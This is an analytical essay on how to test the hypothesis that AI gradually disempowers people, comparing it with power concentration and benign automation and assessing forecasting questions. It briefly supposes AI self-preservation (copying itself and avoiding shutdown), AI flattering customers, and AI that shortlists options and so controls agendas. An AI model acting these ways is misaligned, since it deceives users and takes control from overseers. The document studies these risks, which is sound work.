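A more direct approach is to ask who can settle a decision. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) does this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Boudreaux defines agency as the capacity to set and pursue everything else that people value, and the model deals with the agency people exercise together. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

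Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose, for example, that a planning committee of five people decides by majority. Any three members can settle a case, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. AI could weaken the members' agency in three ways.

1. **Automating people out of decisions.** The council abolishes two seats because software now does part of the work. Any two of the three remaining members can settle a case. People still decide everything, but fewer people take part.
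2. **Adding AIs to the group that decides.** The council then gives votes to two AI systems. Any three of the five voters can settle a case, but only one of the ten minimal coalitions now consists entirely of people. If the council adds two more AI votes, the three people can't settle anything by themselves, while the four AIs can.
3. **Controlling which options people see.** The council goes back to five human members, but an AI system picks three of the twenty proposals for them to consider. Every vote is human, yet nobody can vote for the other seventeen.

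The third way, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, is the hardest to detect because the result depends on where the observer thinks the decision begins. Counting only the votes on the shortlist shows no change in any of the three measures, but if the shortlisting is part of the decision, the AI belongs to every coalition that can get a proposal approved. Clerks and assistants have long drawn up shortlists too, and a committee that sets the criteria and can look through the rejected proposals has lost little control. One check is to show the members all twenty proposals occasionally, without warning, and see whether they choose differently.

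Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state, in which there is a single minimal coalition and it is decisive for every choice. This definition alone is too broad. A human dictator would satisfy it, and so would a jury that has to be unanimous, because its only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors. The end state amounts to disempowerment by AI only if the measure of coalition membership shows that people have dropped out.

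In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives practical reasons for thinking that people could never recover from this end state, which the mathematics doesn't show. The AIs in charge might not agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be complicated and expensive. The last two can be checked long before the end state arrives. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations find out whether they could restore human decision-making. If hospitals, banks and ministries regularly practised doing so and found it easy even after years of heavy AI use, that would be fairly strong evidence against permanent disempowerment.

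Like most of the metrics in the 2025 paper, these measures can look bad even when people have lost no influence. If a city lets AI time its traffic lights, people no longer make thousands of small decisions, but most residents only wanted shorter journeys, and they get them.

### Power concentrating in a few people

Both accounts treat people as one group that either keeps or loses its influence. A third possibility is that most people lose influence to a few others, such as the owners of AI companies and the heads of powerful governments. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this is the more likely outcome if AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people in charge of it want. He thinks the 2025 paper gives little reason to expect everyone to lose power in that case.

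His economic argument is that people would lose their wages but some would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners of capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition between cheaply made copies would push those wages down towards the cost of running the computers, so the systems could save very little. The result would be extremely unequal, but people would still control the money.

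Davidson's political argument is that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. With truthful AI advisers, they would know if they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to strike a deal to prevent it. He can imagine futures in which everyone loses power even though AI is aligned, but guesses that they are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

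Kulveit and colleagues mention concentration of power, but reply that power could also pass to AI systems themselves. AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee, and some systems might in effect own themselves. That explains how owners could lose track of what their machines were doing, but not why they would keep allowing it once they found out.

In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that AI could do what its developers want, and handle conflicts between their wishes tolerably well, and gradual disempowerment could still happen. He accepts Davidson's point only if "aligned" means something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "aligned" means, which data can't settle.

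The remaining disagreement is about whether people with formal authority keep real power. Kulveit points out that the British tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. AI systems in a ministry might likewise serve the ministry as an institution, while the minister approves whatever they propose. Davidson asked why ministers wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. A co-author replied that political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers, so good advice might not save them.

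Kulveit also argued that people who live on investments need the state to protect their property, which gives the state more power over them. Davidson replied that everyone's property already depends on the state. A co-author, answering for Kulveit, said that someone who loses their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good reply, but it applies mainly to people with modest savings, so it fits Davidson's account at least as well as the paper's.

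Duvenaud has also used the history of monarchy to show how owners can lose power, but that history supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. Another commenter pointed out that kings often gave up power because of violence or the threat of it. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, the French beheaded Louis XVI, and later British kings could see what might happen to them if they refused to give up power. If rulers usually lose power this way, people would probably notice a transfer of power to AI. The same commenter thought that writers such as Voltaire also persuaded some aristocrats to give up power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues expect from AI-made culture.

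People also disagree about whether such a decline is bad, which is a question about values. When Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett observed that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy, and asked whether a peaceful decline of human power might be good too.

Davidson tried to make the strongest case for the view he was criticising, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his story, about 20 companies build advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them, so truthful AI sells badly and companies gradually stop offering it. People come to think it reasonable for AI systems to spend resources on goals of their own, and those who object own a shrinking part of the economy. He still thinks changes this large are unlikely, but researchers could look for an early sign of them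 by testing whether AI products become more or less willing to tell customers things they don't want to hear.

Leaving out concentration of power makes some evidence for gradual disempowerment look stronger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gradual disempowerment and concentration of power each have a 20% chance of being right, and the benign account has a 60% chance. Governments then become less responsive to ordinary voters, which had a 60% chance of happening under each of the first two accounts and a 20% chance under the benign one. Each account now has a one-third chance of being right. Someone who had considered only gradual disempowerment, at 20%, and the benign account, at 80%, would have raised gradual disempowerment to about 43%. More evidence of this kind would not help researchers tell whether power had moved to AI or to a human elite. They would have to find out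 whether the people at the top still get what they ask for.

### When no institution visibly changes

In some versions of the hypothesis, every institution looks the same while humans lose power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* predicts that democracy would keep its form but lose its substance, and claims that the loss would be too gradual for anyone to notice until it was irreversible. In the paper's simulation, the loss of human capacity to govern becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. Those figures come from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about any real government.

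Even this version has observable consequences. In it, AI draws attention to dramatic crises, so governments move staff from prevention to emergencies, and economists who forecast slow-moving risks leave because nobody lets them finish their work. An auditor could track the number of these economists and the size of prevention budgets. If both held steady through years of heavy AI use, this version would become much less likely, even though elections had looked normal throughout.

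A country might also keep holding elections after they had stopped affecting policy, and nobody would find out until voters wanted a real change. This version of the hypothesis is sensible, and people can test it by trying to change something important.

If voters change policy when they try, firms take decisions back from AI, and committees can see every option, it is hard to say what influence people have lost. A version of the disempowerment account in which people have lost influence even then doesn't deserve much weight. It predicts the same observations as the benign account, so no observation can count for or against it.

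Proponents also can't keep all their confidence by switching to a version of the hypothesis without visible effects after a version with them fails. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 20% chance, made up of 15% for versions with visible effects and 5% for versions without. If the chance of seeing no effects was 20% under the first group and 80% under both the second group and the benign account, then seeing none lowers the probability of the hypothesis to about 10%. The probability of the versions without visible effects rises only from 5% to about 6%.

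### Where the accounts differ

Attempts to reverse a decision are the best way to distinguish the three accounts. A city dropping a chatbot nobody liked is weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if an agency took back a decision that AI had made for years, against the wishes of those who profited from the system, and kept providing the service. Who made the attempt also matters, because a president might succeed where a million voters had failed. Governments have already withdrawn some automated systems.

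The table's last column describes a world in which AI remains aligned with the people who control it. All three accounts predict the results in the first two rows, but their predictions differ in the other rows.

| Observation | Benign automation | Gradual disempowerment | Power concentrating in a few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, better services and regular elections | Expected | Expected in the relative version | Expected |
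| Wages rise for several years | Expected | Possible before a collapse | Possible before a collapse |
| Ordinary people try to reverse an AI decision | They often succeed, at a reasonable cost | They succeed less and less often | They succeed only if the elite allows it |
| Leaders or owners try to reverse one | They succeed | They increasingly fail, or never think of trying | They succeed |
| Voters change their minds about an important policy | Policy follows, as much as it did before AI | Policy follows neither voters nor leaders | Policy follows leaders and large owners |
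| Reviewers see the options that AI left out | Their choices rarely change, or they correct the AI | Their choices would change, but they can't get the options restored | The omissions suit whoever controls the AI |
| Labour's share of income falls | Ownership spreads, or people choose how to share the gains | More spending serves purposes that no person chose | A few owners receive the gains and decide how to spend them |
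| An organisation switches off its AI for a trial period | Staff can take over | Nobody can take over, including those in charge | Staff can take over if those in charge have paid to keep them trained |

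## Whether predictions should be tied to dates or to AI capability

Most of the differences between the accounts should appear only after AI can do the relevant work and organisations have given it that work, so anyone basing a prediction on them has to specify when to look. A calendar-indexed prediction uses a date, as in "by 2036, voters will have less effect on policy than they had in 2020". A capability-indexed prediction uses a level of ability and a delay, as in "voters will have less effect on policy five years after AI can do most office work as well as experienced staff".

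A prediction tied to a date is easy to check, but if AI progress stalls in 2028, the prediction will fail for a reason that has little to do with whether reliance on AI weakens people's influence. A prediction tied to AI capability avoids this problem because it applies only once AI is good enough, but a proponent can postpone it forever by saying that AI is not good enough yet. Critch's forecast combines the two by giving calendar years for a handover that begins only after AGI exists.

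### The four cases

Each cell in the table gives the probability that the hypothesis is true, given whether AI has become capable enough by a certain year and whether people's influence has fallen by then. The table reuses the invented numbers from the first section. The hypothesis starts with a 20% chance of being true, and influence has a 90% chance of falling if the hypothesis is true and AI is capable enough, and a 10% chance otherwise.

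| | Influence fell | Influence held |
|---|---|---|
| AI became capable | About 69% | About 3% |
| AI did not become capable | 20% | 20% |

The 69% estimate doesn't account for the possibility that power concentrates in a few people. If that possibility also started with a 20% probability and made the fall equally likely, the probability of gradual disempowerment would rise only to about 43%.

If human influence falls without capable AI, something else caused the fall, perhaps an ordinary decline in democracy. Such a fall is not evidence for or against the hypothesis, but it makes later evidence harder to interpret, because a fall that continues after capable AI arrives might have continued without it.

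The last case, in which AI stalls and people keep their influence, is uninformative if AI stalls for technical reasons. We would learn more if governments had stopped AI from becoming capable, against the wishes of the companies building it. This would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who think people can still prevent disempowerment. But it would show that governments could resist competitive pressure when it mattered, which should make us less confident that this pressure is as strong as the hypothesis assumes.

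Someone who checks only the date cannot tell apart the two cases in which influence held, so they end up at the 12% from the first section instead of 3% or 20%.

### Adoption as a middle step

Capable AI cannot weaken anyone's influence if organisations decline to use it. The prediction has three steps: AI becomes capable, organisations hand work and decisions to it, and people lose influence. If people keep their influence despite capable AI, the second step helps show which claim was wrong. If organisations refused to hand over decisions, the mistake was in the claim that competition would pressure them to do so. If they handed over a great deal, the mistake was in claim 3.

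The reason for refusing AI matters. A hospital might keep human doctors because its patients insist on them or because the law requires it, and in both cases people are steering the technology. If it keeps them because the AI costs more, the effect of competition hasn't been tested, so the definition of "capable" should include price.

Adoption takes time, so proponents can reasonably wait for their predictions to come true, but their own argument limits how long. Kulveit and colleagues expect powerful incentives to adopt AI because it can be copied for the cost of computing, works without rest, and faces fewer rules than human labour. A technology with those advantages should spread faster than electricity did. Narayanan expects diffusion to take decades, so ten years of slow adoption after AI had become better and cheaper than people would favour his account over theirs.

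Using AI is also different from handing decisions over to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep those agents for three months. So the pressure to use AI is strong, at least at one AI company, but OpenAI says that people remain central to the work. Their central role isn't yet evidence against the hypothesis, because the agents completed only 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It would be evidence if people still made the decisions once the agents could do nearly all the work.

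The Census Bureau's survey of businesses is the broadest measure of AI adoption in the United States. About 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would pass 50% in early 2031. But the survey counts a bakery that drafts its adverts with a chatbot the same way as a bank that lets AI approve loans, so a high figure would not show that firms had handed over decisions. A low figure can still show that too few firms use AI for the hypothesis to have been tested.

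### How to tell whether AI is capable

The best-known yardstick comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability as the length of task it can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve of this form:

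P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the AI has an even chance of succeeding.

Long time horizons are hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. If a prediction's deadline were counted from when AI reached a horizon of, say, 200 hours, people could therefore disagree about whether AI had reached it.

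METR's tasks are also unlike most jobs. They mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar growth but very different horizons.

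According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR gave AI models new open-ended tasks. One was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Running a ministry is probably more like those tasks than like fixing a program that either works or doesn't.

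The scale can change. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

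The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score to avoid relying on a single set of tasks, but the combined score hides uneven ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, while Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may not extend to other work.

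*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 forum post, raises the deeper objection that nobody has a unit of AI ability that works like a degree Celsius, which is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. This is less damaging to capability-indexed predictions than it sounds, because deciding when a prediction's time limit begins requires knowing only whether AI has passed a certain level. A ranking is enough for that, though it is difficult to choose a level that matters.

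Results from real work suggest that a benchmark score would be a poor measure of capability to tie predictions to. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. In OpenAI's data, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Those ratios depend on extrapolated horizons, but even a much smaller gap would make the period for testing a prediction begin years too early.

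Proponents should also fix the capability level in advance, because it is easy to change later, as forecasts from the AI Futures Project show. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. They made these changes openly and for sensible reasons, but a proponent with the same freedom could keep raising the level whenever AI reached it and people had not lost influence.

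Finally, outsiders have to be able to check whether AI has reached the capability level named in a prediction. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate drew on unreleased models, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) notes that METR's access depends on company policy. A prediction about society should be tied to the capabilities of AI that anyone can buy, because most organisations cannot adopt anything else.

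### What a quiet decade would prove

If people kept their influence for ten years, how much we learned from that would depend on how likely capable AI was to arrive early in the decade. Forecasters disagree widely about this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

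Others are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a much later median date for general AI, 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, and set a demanding standard for general AI, which had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is closer to automating all white-collar work than to automating AI research, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 partly reflects different milestones.

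With the numbers used for the four cases, the effect of these forecasts is simple to calculate. If c is the chance that AI becomes capable early enough to affect people's influence by 2036, a decade in which influence holds has a likelihood ratio of

(0.1c + 0.9(1 − c)) ÷ 0.9 = 1 − 0.89c.

| Chance that AI becomes capable in time | Chance of the hypothesis after a quiet decade, starting at 20% |
|---|---|
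| 90% (a fast forecaster) | About 5% |
| 50% | About 12% |
| 20% (a slow forecaster) | About 17% |

An uneventful decade would therefore count most heavily against a proponent who thinks AI will transform the world in 2027. It would count little against someone who accepts the panel's median, but that person should also be slower to demand expensive precautions against gradual disempowerment before 2036. A proponent cannot reasonably use the fast forecast to argue for urgency and then use the slow one to excuse a failed prediction.

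The fast forecasts create another difficulty because Lifland and colleagues are mainly worried about AI that improves itself rapidly. A sudden takeover in 2028 would end human influence without showing that people could have lost it gradually.

### Whether the hypothesis needs a breakthrough

Predictions of gradual disempowerment need a capability condition, even though Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence through many small changes, without any single transformative advance in AI. Their paper assumes that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role. It allows for gradual progress to that point, but it doesn't say that AI could stop improving now and still disempower everyone. Most failed predictions would therefore be excused if AI really stopped improving, but not just because there was no dramatic leap.

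If small changes add up to disempowerment, some effects should appear before AGI exists. Suppose that by 2032 AI can do bookkeeping and customer service better and more cheaply than people but cannot run a company. Customers of firms that automated those jobs should already find it harder to get what they want than customers of firms that didn't. If several occupations were automated and nobody lost any influence, a proponent who replied that AGI had not yet arrived would be abandoning the claim that small changes add up.

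Proponents could reply that human influence holds until machines have replaced nearly everyone and then collapses, much as wages do in Korinek and Suh's model. This position is coherent, but it makes the danger much harder to see in advance, and proponents should adopt it before they see the results.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over a task, which would then make the takeover more likely. This prediction doesn't require capable AI, because it depends only on what people expect. If employers kept training people for jobs that most employers expected AI to do, that would count against this part of the paper's argument even if AI progress had stalled.

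### One prediction in both forms

A proponent could test the delegation ratchet, the claim that decisions handed to machines become steadily harder to take back, on home insurance claims. A regulator would pick 40 large insurers at random and give each a year to return one region's claims to human staff. An insurer would succeed if its staff then settled claims on time, at a cost no more than 25% above its inflation-adjusted cost before it used AI. Comparing the cost with AI's would be unfair, since a fall in AI's cost alone could make human staff look expensive.

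The prediction tied to a date would be that fewer than half of the insurers succeed in a trial that ends by December 2036.

The capability-indexed prediction would work as follows:

1. The clock starts when an AI product on public sale costs less than experienced claims staff and does at least as well as they do on 500 complete files, marked by experts who don't know who handled each one. Independent testers repeat the comparison every year with new files and the same marking rules.
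2. Two years later, at least half of the insurers let AI settle most of their claims. If they don't, the prediction fails, because competition did not push them to hand the work over.
3. Four years after the clock starts, the regulator completes the trial, and fewer than half of the insurers succeed.

Under the expiry rule, the clock must start by the end of 2032. Before the first comparison, the proponent publishes their estimate of the chance that it will start by then. If it doesn't, the prediction expires untested, and a proponent who put that chance at 90% must admit to having badly misjudged AI progress. They may renew the prediction once, to the end of 2036, without making the comparison any harder for AI to pass. If it expires again, they can no longer cite the ratchet in home insurance as a near-term danger. The trial would end in 2040 at the latest.

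If the dated prediction fails and the capability prediction expires because AI never reached the specified capability, AI was probably late and the ratchet remains untested. If most insurers turn claims processing over to capable AI and later take it back successfully, the ratchet theory is wrong about at least one industry where competition could easily have produced a ratchet.

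## Forecasting questions with fixed resolution rules

The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether AI will cause an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, and it sets numerical thresholds for resolving the question. These criteria are more precise than anything in the proponents' own writing, but neither a Yes nor a No would be much evidence about whether people were gradually losing influence.

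### How experts chose the question

The question began as one expert's suggestion in an interview. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events a year or two ahead. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a fall in population to below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that estimate a lot, usually starting with events around 2030 and moving on to later decades. The linked events form a conditional tree, in which each event branches into yes and no and each path ends in a revised estimate of the risk.

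Staff at the institute turned the suggestions into 75 questions and eventually tested 13 of them in detail. The disempowerment question made the shortlist because, in a quick first round, its answer seemed likely to reduce the disagreement between sceptical and worried forecasters more than any other due by 2030. Forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, and the researchers scored it by its value of information:

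value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no).

D(yes) measures how much a Yes answer would change a forecaster's estimated probability of extinction, and D(no) does the same for a No. The researchers divide the result by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. Scores range from 0%, for a question whose answer would not change the estimate, to 100%, for one as informative as knowing the outcome.

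Among the questions due by 2030, the disempowerment question ranked first in both groups, scoring 3.55% among eight sceptical superforecasters and 1.26% among five concerned experts. One superforecaster produced most of the superforecasters' score. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so the event accounted for half of their original estimate. Their answer scored 25%, and without it the group's average would be about 0.5%. Of the other seven, three would not have changed their estimate and one would have lowered it. The differences between questions were also not statistically significant, so the ranking means very little.

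The method looks more promising than this result. Questions from the interviews that were due by 2030 scored nine times as high, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, although only seven or eight people supplied the scores. But all these scores concern extinction, and nobody has measured how much the question would help forecasters predict a loss of influence that people survive.

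### The triggers and the forecasts

The expert had suggested a "warning shot" in which AI shuts many people out of control over their lives in some important administrative domain, for example by putting them on a blacklist. The question resolves Yes if AI systems do any one of the following in a single country:

| What AI systems do | How many people | For how long | Comparison given by the researchers |
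|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets | At least 1% of the population, or domestic owners of assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over possible financial crime |
| Stop people voting in a national election in a liberal democracy, or throw out their votes | At least 5% of citizens of voting age | One election | Criminal convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
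| Restrict movement, through travel bans or by revoking documents such as passports and driving licences | More than 3% of residents | Three months | The US No Fly List held 81,000 people in 2016 |
| Restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it | More than 10% of the population | Three months | None |
| Legally restrict access to certain kinds or areas of housing or employment | More than 5% of citizens | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

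An asset freeze or a housing ban has to last a year, so it would have to start by the end of 2028 to count before 2030.

Metaculus and Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, both host the question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* Their forecasts differ widely, as do those in the original study.

| Who made the forecast | Date | Number of people | Chance of Yes |
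|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned experts | 2023 | 5 | 37% |
| Sceptical superforecasters | July 2023 | 8 | 16% |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 16 | 7.9% (range 3% to 23%) |
| Manifold | December 2025 | 5 | 34% |

The last figure had apparently gone nine months without a trade, since Manifold showed the same price, number of traders and amount of money traded in March 2025. A related Manifold market, with two traders, put the probability of near-extinction by 2100 at 34% if the event happens and 8% if it doesn't. With so few traders, these numbers are closer to personal opinions than to market prices. The wide spread may also reflect different readings of the rules, which would cover some fairly ordinary events.

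### Testing the question both ways

Ordinary fraud controls could come close to resolving the question Yes. One per cent of the UK's population is about 670,000 people, and British banks had already frozen more accounts than that in a single year. Some of those accounts presumably belonged to companies, or to people with several accounts. The figure also includes freezes of any length, while the question counts only those that AI systems cause and that last a year. But a backlog of fraud investigations could make many freezes last that long. The rules also do not define an AI system or require the freezes to be mistakes, so criminals correctly locked out by a bank's software would count.

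The rules also set no minimum size for the country. In Iceland, 1% of the population is about 4,000 people, so one badly run bank might be enough. The question about robots taking over physical work counts only countries with at least 20 million people, and the same minimum here would easily have avoided this problem. The alternative test, based on the value of frozen assets, is much harder to pass in a large economy. Several Chinese banks froze more than $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022, but the threshold of 0.5% of China's GDP was about $90 billion that year.

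Internet access is probably the easiest trigger to meet. Suppose a parliament bars children under 16 from social media, and the platforms use AI to estimate users' ages. Children under 16 make up more than a tenth of the population in most countries, so AI would be keeping over 10% of people from part of the internet. The websites would still be legal, so the question might well resolve Yes. Yet an elected parliament would have chosen the policy and could repeal it, which is what the benign automation account predicts.

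The question could also resolve No despite serious disempowerment. By 2029, for example, the ministers of a large country might approve whatever their AI systems propose, and voters might be unable to change policy whichever party they elect. Everyone would still have a bank account, a passport and a vote, so none of the five triggers would apply. The question measures whether people have access to such things, not whether their choices have any effect, which is what relative disempowerment is about.

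Even as a measure of access, the question has gaps. An AI system that wrongly cut off a tenth of a country's welfare claimants would probably not count, because the list does not mention public benefits. A screening tool that led private landlords everywhere to reject the same 5% of citizens would probably not count either, unless the restriction were a legal one. A user on Manifold complained that the criteria were far from what most people would call administrative disempowerment, and suggested using an AI takeover of a national government instead. That would be easier to recognise, but it would not be a gradual loss.

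The expert's original suggestion was better in one respect, because it required both significant harm and an inadequate response, such as a poor workaround or "security theater". McCaslin and colleagues wanted their questions to be easy to resolve, and they removed conditions that made an answer too predictable. In this case, they removed the condition that would have tested whether people could correct the problem. They kept such a condition in their question about AI causing more than a million deaths, which asks a panel of experts whether the world's response made a repeat less likely. A third question asks whether a large company's AI causes a second disaster of the same kind within five years of the first. This comes closer to testing whether institutions respond to feedback, although each disaster must cause $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths to count.

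Because both accounts could produce either answer, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If, to use invented numbers, a Yes has a 15% chance under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and a 10% chance under the benign account, a No would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 20% to about 19%. A No in 2030 would therefore not justify concluding that the danger has passed.

### How much one good question can settle

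Better wording would help, but even a well-written question may not do much to change the minds of people who disagree about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report on an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. All the concerned participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups looked for questions, mostly due by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

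The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they had heard in the discussions. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5%.

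This is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising answer could close much more of the gap. Halving the disagreement would take about 14 independent questions of this quality, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. But questions about AI are not independent, and the institute does not know how strongly the answers are related. It also points out that if a single question could resolve most of a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

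Most of the disagreement concerned what would happen long after 2030. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But when the institute asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Neither group will be very surprised if people still appear to be in charge in 2036, nine years before even the concerned group's date, and a dispute about the final outcome will probably still be open.

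Evidence about gradual disempowerment could show more than the 5% figure suggests, because the project covered existential catastrophe by any route, while the case for gradual disempowerment includes claims about intermediate steps that people can check much sooner. The figure also depends on people knowing what would change their minds, and they may not. When the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study rated questions due by 2030 twice, about two months apart, the correlation between their two sets of scores was only 0.03. The first round was much more hurried and some wording changed, but the result is still a reason to distrust anyone's predictions about how they will react to evidence.

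The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A negative answer would have reassured the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Near-term economic effects seemed unlikely to change either group's view much. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is a theoretical argument with several steps, so sceptics are likely to want each step demonstrated separately. A question about one step is therefore more useful than a question about the whole hypothesis.

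### Writing a better question

The question writers at the Forecasting Research Institute considered several versions of each idea. They asked how much of the expert's meaning each version captured, how it might resolve Yes or No for the wrong reason, how easily someone could settle it, and how much effort it would demand of forecasters. Their successes and mistakes, together with questions by other writers, suggest some rules:

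- Name a source, and decide in advance what happens if it disappears. A question about robot football, which the institute took from a forecasting website for comparison, lapses if the organisation that runs the competition closes down.
- Choose a baseline and a threshold that ordinary events are unlikely to cross. One question about declining institutions would count a net shift of 2 million people from democratic to autocratic rule, which a coup in one small country could cause.
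- Connect the outcome to AI. The same question requires only that a very capable AI system exists, not that it had anything to do with the decline.
- Appoint someone to settle unclear cases. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, suggests a "resolution council" for questions that no published source can answer.

That list also includes questions about what percentage of GDP will go to salaries in 2028 and 2035, and how many working hours people will spend overseeing AI. Those questions specify a quantity and a date, but a proponent would still have to say which answers would count against the hypothesis. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) presents an automated system that turns research papers into yes-or-no questions with probabilities attached. The system could write questions about gradual disempowerment, but proponents would have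 no more reason to accept its thresholds than thresholds set by a critic.

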